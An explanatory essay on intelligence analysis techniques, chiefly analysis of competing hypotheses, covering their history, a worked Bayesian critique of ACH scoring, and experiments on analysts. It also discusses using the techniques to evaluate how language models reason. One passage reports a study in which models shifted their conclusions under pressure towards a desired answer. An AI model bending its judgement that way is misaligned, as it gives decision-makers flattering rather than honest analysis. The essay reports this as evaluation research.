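# Intelligence analysis techniques as tests of how language models reason from ambiguous evidence

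## What are structured analytic techniques, and how could they test a language model?

An intelligence analyst works out what is happening, or what is likely to happen, from material that other people have collected, such as intercepted messages, satellite photographs, informants' accounts and newspapers. The analyst then writes a judgement for an official or commander who has to make a decision. A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure that makes the analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. For example, the analyst might fill in a table that sets evidence against explanations, or list the assumptions behind a judgement. Intelligence services developed these procedures for people, but researchers have since given some of them to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This raises the question of whether a model's performance on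 them can show how well it reasons from poor evidence.

Intelligence analysts work from poor evidence, and hard work can only partly improve it. *A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA's manual of techniques, lists incomplete and ambiguous information among the persistent problems of the job, and adds that foreign actors often conceal their intentions and capabilities. Analysts often cannot repeat an observation they doubt, as a chemist usually can, and the people they study may be planting false reports. Kristian Gustafson, a scholar of intelligence at Brunel University, argues in an essay for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum that intelligence services adopted structured methods because the task is unusually difficult, not because analysts lacked skill.

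The American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons had all these problems. US agencies wrote it jointly in about three weeks and concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Some of the evidence was ambiguous. CIA analysts thought the high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were parts for uranium centrifuges, while Department of Energy specialists thought they were more suitable for artillery rockets. Some was false, including the account of a defector code-named Curveball, who described mobile germ-weapons laboratories and admitted years later that he had invented them. Much evidence was also missing, because UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998. In its absence, analysts assumed that Iraq was probably hiding weapons as it had before,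 and a failure to find any looked to them like good concealment.

That last step is almost a pure case of confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or reading evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A related habit, anchoring, is giving too much weight to what one saw first, so that later reports shift one's judgement less than they should. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists both among the chief biases in intelligence work, along with mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders would act as one's own leaders would.

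### Where the techniques came from

Much of the thinking goes back to Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who moved from operations to analysis in 1975 and soon afterwards came across the work of psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Between 1978 and 1986 he wrote a series of articles explaining findings from cognitive psychology in terms analysts could use. The CIA circulated them internally, and they later became public as a book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Its opening chapter, *Thinking About Thinking* (1999), starts from the finding that people have no conscious experience of most of what happens in their minds. If that is right, warning analysts about bias will not help much, since they cannot notice the bias as it happens. Heuer's remedy was for analysts to write out their reasoning so that they and others could inspect it. His best-known procedure, analysis of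 competing hypotheses, began in 1984 as the core of a course on Soviet deception.

Two intelligence failures, over the attacks of 11 September 2001 and over Iraq, then turned a specialist interest into official policy. Most post-mortems on the attacks dealt with relations between the CIA and the FBI, but RAND researchers who interviewed analysts across the US agencies thought analysis was central too. In 2004 Congress passed a law that created a Director of National Intelligence and called for standards of analysis. The Director's office (ODNI) set these out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). According to Gustafson, British services moved the same way under political pressure.

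The manuals date from the same years. The CIA released the public edition of its primer in 2009, but it was already using a version when the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a companion to it, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008). In 2010 Heuer and Randolph Pherson published a much larger handbook, *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, with fifty techniques in the first edition and fifty-five in the second. Agencies adopted the techniques with little evidence that they worked. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methodologists in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured whether the techniques improved its analysis.

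### Five techniques

In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst rates how well each item of evidence fits every hypothesis and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The aim is to find diagnostic evidence, which is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. If the aluminium tubes suited rockets about as well as centrifuges, they were weak evidence of a nuclear programme, however alarming they looked.

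In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists the assumptions behind a judgement and asks what would follow if each were false. For the 2002 estimate, the list would have included the belief that Iraq had kept its old weapons.

Devil's advocacy means building the strongest case against the favoured conclusion. According to *Devil's Advocacy*, an online summary of the method, the advocate first sets out the main judgement with its key assumptions and supporting evidence, which requires understanding the view under attack. The name comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century to help vet nominees, and American intelligence officials tried to set up their own programme after the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, as described in CIA's *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*.

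In a premortem, the analyst supposes that the favoured judgement has turned out to be wrong and works backwards to explain why. The cause might be a misread report or a possibility nobody considered. The analyst does not have to argue for any particular rival conclusion.

In red-cell analysis, analysts reason about a situation from the adversary's position, with the adversary's aims, knowledge and constraints. This directly counters mirror imaging. In the case of Iraq, analysts would have asked why a ruler without such weapons might behave as though he had them. Saddam Hussein later gave his American interrogators one reason: he did not want to look weak to Iran.

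Red-cell analysis, in which the model does the reasoning, is easily confused with "red teaming" in AI. Intelligence manuals often use other names for red-cell analysis, and an online summary of the method is titled *Red Team Analysis*. People who work on AI use "red teaming" to mean attacking an AI system to find its faults, for example by trying to coax a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions.

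Nobody knew in 2002 which assumption about Iraq to worry about, so the fact that all five techniques look powerful when applied twenty years later is weak evidence that they would have changed the estimate.

### Aid, task and scoring guide

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to act as an assistant that follows instructions. Developers call the model an agent when it works through a task in several steps, choosing its next action and perhaps using tools such as a search engine. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

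Most benchmarks reward correct answers, but an analyst's reader needs more than that. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports tests of fourteen leading models under neutral conditions and again under pressure towards a particular conclusion. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the ones that shifted most under pressure. In open-source intelligence, which uses publicly available material, the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found that evaluation lags far behind demonstrations of what models can do. Gustafson holds that AI remains poorly suited to ambiguity, uncertainty and deception. Structured techniques could test this empirical claim because they break a judgement into steps that someone can mark.

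Researchers can use a technique with a model in three ways, only two of which involve grading the model by the technique.

One way to use a structured technique with a language model is as an aid, an instruction meant to improve the model's answer. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, did this with HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases. They took research papers, company filings, accident reports and accounts of computer failures, removed the conclusions, and had models propose explanations worth investigating. Fifteen models attempted the cases both in a single pass and as agents that could choose from twelve techniques adapted from Heuer and Pherson's handbook. These included ACH, an assumptions check, devil's advocacy, a premortem and a form of red-cell analysis. A language model acting as judge then compared the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders so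 that position would not decide the result. Access to the techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60. By comparison, a little over 360 points separated the best and worst models when they worked without the techniques.

A structured analytic technique can test a language model when someone marks the model's work at each step. There are few clean examples. A partial one is an experiment in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025), in which two OpenAI models, now several generations old, rated pairs of statements from 0 (inconsistent) to 10 (consistent). The statements included evidence and hypotheses about a downed aircraft. Rating one piece of evidence against one hypothesis is roughly what an analyst does to fill a single cell of an ACH table, and a marker with an agreed key could score each rating. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and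 colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model sorts evidence for and against rival claims and a person can overrule it. They studied how four professionals worked with the system and walked through scenarios from intelligence, law and medicine. The model fills in something very like an ACH table, but nobody marks its entries against a key, so the system helps a person argue but doesn't measure how well the model reasons.

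The remaining use is as a scoring guide, a list of qualities for marking any analysis, whether or not its author followed a technique. The nine standards in ICD 203 work this way. They include explaining uncertainty and separating the underlying information from the analyst's assumptions and judgements. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) turned them into a scorecard for AI systems. Researchers published in the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) rated the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on ODNI's rating scale and compared it with the work of human analysts. The models were weak at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, and distinguishing facts from assumptions and judgements. They scored best on analysis of alternatives, relevance and clear argument, which the researchers group as communication.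 This pattern is a concern for readers of such reports because fluent prose can hide weak sourcing.

A report can also score well on a guide of this kind for how it expresses uncertainty, even if its probabilities are wrong. To detect that, evaluators need to check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an analyst is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they give a 70 per cent chance should happen. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of risk estimates by language models, treats calibration as a condition that any reliable estimator must meet, along with sensitivity, which means that new and relevant evidence should move the estimate in the right direction.

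The three uses are distinct. Even if ACH improves a model's answers because it captures something about good reasoning, it does not follow that a model's skill at ACH measures how well it reasons. When a technique serves as an aid, its effect is measured by some other instrument, which in HypoArena was a model judge's verdict on the final answers. Skill with a calculator likewise does not measure understanding of physics, although using one raises marks in a physics exam.

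The gain may have causes other than the technique. Any instruction to work in stages gives a model more text in which to reason and a second chance to catch slips, and a judge may score an answer higher just because it is neatly organised. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to compare the technique with an unstructured second look on which the model spends the same effort.

A drop in score is just as hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues examined some of the agents' intermediate work and found cases where an agent had developed several plausible explanations but submitted too few of them. Such an agent might carry out the technique well and still score worse, and the benchmark would not show this because its formal scoring covers only the final submission. To use a technique as a measure, someone has to grade how well the agent carries out each step, then check that the grades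 predict something else worth knowing, such as accuracy on new cases where the truth is known.

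## How does analysis of competing hypotheses work, and when does it mislead?

Anyone grading a model's use of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has to know what each step requires and whether following every step properly leads to the right answer. Each step makes sense on its own, but the method ends with a count, which can favour the wrong hypothesis even when the analyst has filled in the whole table carefully.

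Heuer described analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in a chapter of the same name in his 1999 book. He was worried about satisficing, decision researchers' term for settling for the first answer that seems good enough. Comparing all the explanations at once would prevent this, but few people can hold five hypotheses in mind and check every new report against each of them, so ACH has analysts make the comparison on paper.

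### The eight steps

1. The analyst lists the hypotheses, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds, and nobody judges any of them until all are on the table. Heuer sets no correct number, though he thinks more than seven may be unmanageable.
2. The analyst lists the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. "Evidence" is meant broadly here and includes the analyst's own assumptions, as well as things that have not happened. If an army were about to attack, what preparations would it have made by now, and has it made them?
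3. The analyst draws up a matrix, a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Each cell gets a rating: consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or not applicable (N/A). The analyst works along the rows, rating one item against every hypothesis before going on to the next item.
4. The analyst refines the matrix by rewording, adding or merging hypotheses and by adding any evidence that was influencing the judgement from outside the table. Items that do not help to choose between the hypotheses come out, and go into a separate list as a record.
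5. The analyst now works down the columns, taking one hypothesis at a time and trying to disprove it. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistent ratings is probably the most likely.
6. The analyst asks how far this conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if those items were wrong, misleading or open to another reading. Heuer also puts the check for planted evidence here.
7. The analyst reports how likely all the hypotheses are, and not just the leading one. Heuer points out that "probably true" could mean anything from 55 to 85 per cent, so a reader needs to know what else might be the case.
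8. The analyst names future events that would suggest the judgement is going wrong. Writing them down in advance makes it harder to explain them away later.

When listing hypotheses, the analyst should drop one only if there is positive evidence against it, not just a lack of evidence for it. Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which came after US agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. He argues that analysts using ACH would have listed the possibility that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations. If that were true, they would have expected to see few or no signs of preparation, so the absence of signs could not have been a reason to drop the hypothesis.

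Heuer considers the matrix the most important step because it shows which evidence is diagnostic. His sample matrix, with invented ratings, covers whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Heuer rates Saddam Hussein's public statement on retaliation as consistent with every hypothesis, since Saddam might say one thing and do another, so the statement doesn't help in choosing between them. An increase in Iraq's radio broadcasts to its agents is more useful because it would be more likely if Iraq were planning to retaliate.

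A hypothesis's inconsistency score is the number of inconsistent ratings in its column. Consistent ratings are not counted because, Heuer argues, an analyst can list a lot of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas solid evidence against one is hard to find and means more.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has moved troops to its border, and an analyst initially thinks it equally likely that they are there for an exercise (H1) or to attack (H2). The analyst then receives three pieces of evidence. An informant reports that a brigade has cancelled all leave. An allied intelligence service reports cancelled leave in what the analyst takes to be a different brigade. Satellite photographs show no field hospitals near the border.

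All the numbers in this example are invented. Heuer gives no rule for turning a probability into a rating, so the example rates an item as inconsistent with a hypothesis if the item's probability under that hypothesis is below 0.5.

| Evidence | Probability if exercise (H1) | Probability if attack (H2) | Rating for H1 | Rating for H2 | Likelihood ratio, H1 to H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First brigade cancels leave | 0.4 | 0.9 | I | C | 4/9 |
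| Second brigade cancels leave | 0.4 | 0.9 | I | C | 4/9 |
| No field hospitals | 0.9 | 0.05 | C | I | 18 |
| Total | | | 2 inconsistent | 1 inconsistent | about 3.6 |

There are two inconsistencies against an exercise and one against an attack, so the ACH score favours an attack.

The last column leads to the opposite conclusion. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable either way and gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis. Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, shows how to use the ratio. Writing P(E | H) for the probability of evidence E if hypothesis H is true, and P(H | E) for the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in, the rule is:

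P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With several items of evidence, the analyst can multiply by each ratio in turn, provided the items are independent under each hypothesis. In this example, if the analyst knew whether the troops were on exercise or preparing an attack, learning that one brigade's leave was cancelled would not help predict whether the other's was.

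The odds in the example start at 1. Multiplying them by 4/9, 4/9 and 18 gives about 3.6 to 1 in favour of an exercise, or a probability of about 78 per cent. A count of two against one does not show that the missing hospitals outweigh the two cancelled leaves. Together, the cancelled leaves are about five times as probable before an attack as before an exercise, but the missing hospitals are eighteen times as probable before an exercise as before an attack.

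Suppose the analyst then discovers that both reports of cancelled leave came from the same informant and described the same brigade, so one item was counted twice. Removing the duplicate leaves each hypothesis with one inconsistency, and the ACH score is a tie. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of an exercise become 4/9 times 18, or 8 to 1, which raises its probability to about 89 per cent.

### What the score leaves out

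A finer scale accounts for the strength of evidence a little better. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a version in which analysts rate each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative numbers. If the cancelled leaves each count −1 against an exercise and the missing hospitals count −2 against an attack, the original example becomes a tie. A tie is better than the wrong answer, but the evidence actually favours an exercise by more than three to one.

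The tally would agree with Bayes' rule only if its cells contained logarithms of probabilities, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The natural logarithm of 0.4 is about −0.9 and that of 0.05 is about −3.0, so the missing hospitals should count more than three times as much as one cancelled leave. The sum would also have to include the consistent cells, since the logarithm of 0.9 is small but not zero.

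Leaving out the consistent cells can matter more than it does here. Mandel and colleagues give a case in which hypothesis A is highly consistent with four items and highly inconsistent with a fifth, while hypothesis B is neutral on three, consistent with one and mildly inconsistent with the fifth. B scores better, at −1 to A's −2, though it explains almost nothing. This kind of score can also ignore a lot of support. If four independent items are each 90 per cent probable under one hypothesis and 50 per cent probable under its rival, together they multiply the odds in favour of the first by more than ten, but both hypotheses still have an inconsistency score of zero.

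Heuer argues for concentrating on inconsistency because he thinks researchers make progress by rejecting hypotheses and tentatively keeping those they cannot refute. Mandel and colleagues suspect that this misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper, who was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes. Intelligence hypotheses are mostly about particular situations, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report can seldom rule one out. The missing field hospitals, for example, make an attack unlikely but not impossible. The problem therefore belongs to inductive logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes as being about how far premises support a conclusion they may not guarantee.

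Counting inconsistent items is an odd method even for refuting hypotheses. If an item were impossible under a hypothesis, observing it would rule that hypothesis out, whatever the other evidence. The simple count gives such an item one mark, the same as weaker evidence such as cancelled leave.

The score also leaves out starting probabilities, an objection raised in the US National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a report on what the behavioural and social sciences could offer analysts. Armies hold exercises far more often than they invade, so an analyst might start by giving an attack only a 10 per cent chance. The three original items would then raise the probability of an exercise from 90 to about 97 per cent. If the country had just issued an ultimatum, the analyst might instead start with an exercise at 10 per cent. The same evidence, and therefore the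 same matrix, would raise that to only 28 per cent, leaving an attack more likely.

An analyst might try to correct this by entering "exercises are more common than invasions" as a row of evidence, which Heuer's broad definition allows. But the row would count as one more inconsistency against an attack, whether exercises were twice or a hundred times as common.

An ACH score also depends on how the analyst divides the evidence into items. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, object that ACH gives no guidance on how to do this, or on what to do when items depend on each other. They also cite an experiment in which people using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated items as independent. In the border example, the analyst could replace "no field hospitals" with three rows: no field hospitals, no blood supplies and no extra ambulances.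 If all three are inconsistent with an attack, the count against an attack rises from one to three while the count against an exercise stays at two, so ACH now favors an exercise. The analyst has learned almost nothing new, since an army that has not moved its hospitals has probably not moved its blood supplies either.

Bayes' rule can deal with this, but only if the analyst asks how probable each further item is given both the hypothesis and the evidence already counted. If the hospitals are absent, the absence of blood supplies may be close to certain under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. An exact copy of an earlier report has a ratio of exactly 1. An analyst who multiplies the ratios as if the items were independent will be misled more badly than by a simple count, because each extra copy multiplies the odds again.

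Nicholaos Jones, a philosopher at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, argued in a 2018 critique that ACH is unstable. When every hypothesis conflicts with some of the evidence, as is usual in hard cases, the ranking can depend on whether the analyst enters a general finding as one row or several. He still thinks ACH does about as well as its main rivals, including Bayesian reasoning, at ranking hypotheses, being easy to use and limiting bias. Jones considers two fixes and rejects both. He finds a rule that favours general items over specific ones arbitrary and too strong, and he objects that weighting items by how diagnostic they are still leaves analysts to decide what a single item is.

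All of this assumes that the true hypothesis is in the table. Suppose the troops are there to frighten the neighbouring country into a concession, with no plan to attack. The army would cancel leave conspicuously and might not bother with hospitals, so each of the three items might have a probability of 0.8. If the analyst had listed this hypothesis and started with equal probabilities for all three hypotheses, Bayes' rule would put it at about 74 per cent and an exercise at 21. The ACH score would favour it too, with no inconsistencies. But neither method can favour a hypothesis that nobody wrote down. Bayes' rule may even look worse here, because it divides all the probability between the listed hypotheses and produces a confident 78 per cent for the wrong one. With ACH, both columns contain an inconsistency, which might prompt an alert analyst to look for a hypothesis that fits all the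 evidence.

### What "consistent" means

Analysts filling in the same cell of an ACH matrix may be answering different questions. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, point out that the method doesn't define "consistency." One analyst might take it as the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and another as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Others might ask whether one necessarily follows from the other, or only whether it plausibly does. Mandel and Tetlock suspect that analysts most often judge how much the evidence resembles what the hypothesis brings to mind. Psychologists call this the representativeness heuristic and have traced several biases to it. If they are right, a technique meant to reduce bias often relies on a heuristic that can cause it.

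The choice can reverse a rating. Suppose the initial probability of an attack is 10 per cent, and the analyst then learns only that one brigade has cancelled leave. The probability of cancelled leave given an attack is 0.9, so the cell should be "consistent". The probability of an attack given cancelled leave is 0.2, which would make the cell "inconsistent" on the same cut-off. Only the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio. Heuer's chapter comes close to specifying that probability. As an optional refinement, he suggests putting a number in each cell by asking how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. A British Ministry of Defence handbook, which Mandel and colleagues quote, tells analysts to ask the same question.

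Tim van Gelder, an Australian philosopher who works on mapping arguments, thinks the problem is more than a missing definition. He argues that an item of evidence is consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis only in combination with other assumptions. The missing hospitals count against an attack only if this army normally brings hospitals forward first, and only if the satellite would have detected them. Those assumptions may need evidence of their own, and the matrix has nowhere to put them. Van Gelder also complains that ACH treats hypotheses as a flat list, when some are versions of others, and that it requires too many small judgements. A matrix with seven hypotheses and thirty items has 210 cells, most of which will make little difference to the answer. On his website, under *Hypothesis Testing*, he promotes an alternative called hypothesis mapping, which borrows from diagrams of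 arguments.

### Is the score supposed to decide?

Heuer would probably have said that he never proposed much of what these critics attack. His chapter calls the count "only a rough ranking", because some evidence matters more than the rest and a plus or minus cannot show degrees of inconsistency. He tells the analyst, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." If the analyst's judgment differs from the matrix's ranking, the analyst has presumably left something out of the matrix and should add it. On this view, ACH helps analysts organise their thoughts and leave a record that colleagues can dispute.

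ACH does better in the border example if the analyst does everything Heuer recommends. He advises checking how far the conclusion depends on a few items. The analyst would then see that the case against an attack consists entirely of the missing hospitals, and would look harder at that evidence. Heuer also recommends going back to the sources, which might well reveal that the reports of cancelled leave had a single origin. From there, a sensible person could reach the right answer without any arithmetic.

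This is a good defence of the procedure as a whole, but not of the score. The analyst must use judgement to reach a sound conclusion, and the method gives little guidance on how to weigh one strong item of evidence against two weak ones. Heuer also claimed that ACH does more than organise people's thoughts. The same chapter describes it as a "surprisingly effective, proven process" that improves the odds of a right answer. When members of an online forum suggested in 2010 that someone should test ACH, he asked, in a message that Mandel and Tetlock quote, whether a "common sense judgment" in its favour was not enough. Theory cannot settle whether ACH improves people's answers, so this has to be tested in experiments.

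Others have tried to fix the score. Software from the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), developed with Heuer, lets analysts rate the credibility and relevance of each item and uses these ratings to calculate the inconsistency score. This accounts for differences in source quality but not for dependence between sources, and a highly credible item can still be nearly useless for choosing between hypotheses. In 2005, Marco Valtorta and colleagues proposed a version of ACH that adds Bayesian analysis, and Simon Pope and Audun Jøsang combined ACH with subjective logic, a formal system that lets analysts express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

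Bayesian versions fix the arithmetic, but they need numbers that analysts rarely have. In the original border example, the result depends heavily on the guess that an attacking army would leave its hospitals behind only 5 per cent of the time. If the true figure were 20 per cent, the probability of an exercise would fall from 78 per cent to 47, and an attack would become slightly more likely than an exercise. The analyst could not find the right figure in any archive. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the US agencies' joint estimates, raised a related concern in 2007, when it said that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

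The National Research Council committee disagreed. It thought analysts could guard against false precision by recalculating with different plausible assumptions and reporting a range. It also noted that intelligence analysts had already applied Bayes' rule to the Cuban missile crisis and to the risk of war in the Middle East. I find the committee's answer persuasive as far as it goes. A range of 47 to 78 per cent is not very satisfying, but readers can see from it that the judgement depends on one uncertain assumption about hospitals, which they cannot see from "two inconsistencies against one".

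### Marking a model that disagrees with the score

Suppose a researcher gives a language model the border case, asks it to use ACH, and grades its final answer by whether it matches the hypothesis with the lowest inconsistency score. A model that counts the inconsistent ratings and predicts an attack gets full marks. A model that fills in the matrix correctly, but concludes that an exercise is more likely because the missing hospitals are such strong evidence against an attack, is marked wrong. Yet the second model reasoned better, and arguably followed Heuer more faithfully, since he told analysts not to let the matrix decide.

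The grader needs one answer key for the ratings and another for the conclusion, and the instructions need to define "consistent". Bayes' rule can supply the answer key for the conclusion in an invented case with stated probabilities, but usually not in a realistic one, because experts may reasonably disagree about the likelihoods.

A model that disagrees with the score has not necessarily reasoned well. It might choose an exercise because that hypothesis came first in the list, or because it has read about many troop movements that ended peacefully. The second reason could justify favouring an exercise at the start, unless the case specified even odds. A researcher can test the model's reasoning by changing the case slightly and seeing whether the answer changes. Swapping the order of the hypotheses should make no difference. If the researcher raises the chance that an attacking army would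 leave its hospitals behind from 5 to 20 per cent, every rating in the matrix stays the same, but the model should become much less confident that the troops are on exercise. If the researcher reveals that the two reports of cancelled leave are the same report, the model should become more confident that they are.

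## Do the techniques improve human judgement?

If people who follow a technique are no more accurate than people who ignore it, a language model's skill at following it is weak evidence that the model reasons well, because the model may just be good at filling in tables. Intelligence agencies teach these techniques, but there is surprisingly little evidence on whether they improve people's judgement. There have been about half a dozen controlled experiments on ACH, most of them small, and very little research on other techniques.

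Accuracy, coherence and bias are separate outcomes. Accuracy is whether the answer is right. Coherence is whether someone's probabilities obey the rules of probability, for example that the chances of all the possible answers add up to 100 per cent. A detective who gives each of four suspects a 25 per cent chance is coherent, but the estimate doesn't help identify the culprit. Bias here mainly means confirmation bias and anchoring.

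### Accuracy

The most direct evidence comes from a study of fifty trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had been in the job for an average of 14 months (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019, *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*). Half, chosen at random, were trained in ACH for half a day and then had to use it. The others worked as they liked and were trained afterwards.

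The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the region's population. The analysts had twelve facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke and whether he had a job, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If one treats the facts as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he was a Conda, the tribe with 30 per cent of the population, and a 31 per cent chance that he was a Dengo, the largest tribe.

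| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Took some account of how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Put all four tribes in the right order | 1 of 25 | 2 of 16 |
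| Picked the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(The smaller totals leave out analysts who did not write down enough to score.)

ACH clearly changed how people worked, and the first two rows show changes Heuer would have wanted. But most of the ACH users ignored the population shares, which aren't part of the method, and its coarse rating scale helped produce many ties. The ACH users were no better at finding the right tribe, which random guessing would have found about six times in 25.

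The analysts also gave each tribe a probability, which a companion analysis compared with the Bayesian answer. Those using ACH were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, and the others by 21. With groups this small, the gap could easily be luck. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from ACH reducing the error by 2 points to ACH increasing it by 11. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that ACH does harm, but it makes a large benefit on this kind of task unlikely.

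Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored all twelve facts and copied the population shares would have been off by less than 10 points, and one who gave each of the four answers 25 per cent would have been off by less than 14.

The experiment is a limited test of ACH for two reasons. First, it compared ACH with a fairly orderly alternative. The comparison group was told to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why the alternatives failed, and 16 of its 25 members drew up a table unprompted. Second, the ACH group did not follow the method closely. Only five of its 25 members relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as the rule requires, while 19 also counted the evidence in favour, which may have been wise given the faults of the inconsistency score.

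This therefore tested ACH as analysts actually use it, which is arguably the test an agency should care about. Dhami and colleagues note that the British Ministry of Defence's handbook also departs from the rule by having analysts add up all their scores, not just the inconsistent ones. They also cite a 2007 report that army intelligence officers resisted using ACH after training and repeated instruction.

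Other results on accuracy are mixed. Artner and colleagues describe a study published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000, in which analysts at American military intelligence centres worked on two problems. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy on one and made little difference on the other. In a later experiment, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise, people playing the part of analysts estimated probabilities before and after using ACH. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from a control group's, and the average of their judgements was further from the truth after they used ACH.

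### Coherence

Much of the error in the tribe experiment arose because the analysts' four probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. The totals averaged 177 per cent among ACH users and 154 per cent among the others, though the difference between the groups could again be chance. People often give totals that are too high when they judge several possibilities one at a time, because each seems fairly plausible on its own. When the same analysts judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their totals were close to 100 per cent.

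Nothing in ACH prompts an analyst to check the total. Adjusting each analyst's figures to add up to 100 cut the average error by about a third and shrank the gap between the two groups to about one point. Any harm ACH did to accuracy here therefore came mostly from figures that didn't add up, which a spreadsheet could have corrected. Averaging the adjusted figures of all fifty analysts brought the error down to 9 points, but averaging reduced the error in random numbers by a similar amount. It improved the ordering of the tribes only for the real judgements.

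A fair objection to this work is that intelligence reports do not give exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel ran an experiment with vaguer evidence on 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. Each participant read six cases about graffiti and judged whether the suspect was a gang member or a street artist. According to a background check, one answer was "likely" or "highly likely". Two informants, with reliability ratings like those NATO uses, each backed one of the answers.

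The experiment cannot show whether ACH made anyone more accurate, because the cases had no true answer. But the participants had first said what probability they attached to each phrase and rating, so the researchers could work out what each person should have concluded given those probabilities.

By that standard, the evidence should have moved both groups an average of 33 points away from even odds, but they moved only 13. People's final choice matched the answer they had just called more probable about three-quarters of the time. ACH made no significant difference to either result. The probabilities people gave the two answers again added up to more than 100 per cent, with or without ACH.

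The cases also came in mirror-image pairs, with the evidence for "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a consistent person would swap the probabilities too. ACH users' answers differed from an exact swap by 22 points on average and the others' by 18, a difference of borderline statistical significance. This is some evidence against the assumption that a written procedure makes judgements more repeatable.

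The ACH tables also contained an error that the method should have prevented. If a participant thought informants of a certain grade were right only half the time, a claim from one of them should have counted equally for both hypotheses. In the tables, it still favoured the hypothesis the informant had named, about a third as strongly as a claim from a source the participant considered certain. Rating every cell did not prevent this error. The other group filled in no tables to compare, so ACH may not have caused it.

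### Bias

Heuer designed ACH largely to counter confirmation bias, so it should work best against that bias. The bias appears in realistic tasks. In a 1989 experiment, pairs of army analysts estimated where an enemy would attack, then received 45 reports that together supported the two most likely routes equally. The pairs tended to become more confident in the route they had first chosen, and sometimes dismissed contrary reports as deception.

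In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tried to replicate that finding and test whether ACH would help. They recruited 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and gave them sixty items of evidence about the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The possible explanations were that sailors rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction caused a spark, or that a crewman planted a device. Nobody has established which is correct, so this experiment could not measure accuracy either.

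The evidence came in four batches. The early ones favoured over-ramming and sabotage, but the researchers judged that friction had the least evidence against it by the end. A participant who was not anchored on the early evidence should therefore have become more confident in friction. Average confidence in friction rose from 23 to 32 points out of 100 among the twelve participants who used ACH, and fell from 30 to 29 among the twelve who did not. The difference between the groups was not significant, and both still rated over-ramming most likely. Cheikes and colleagues call their evidence on anchoring weak, since participants may simply have disagreed with them about how to weigh the evidence.

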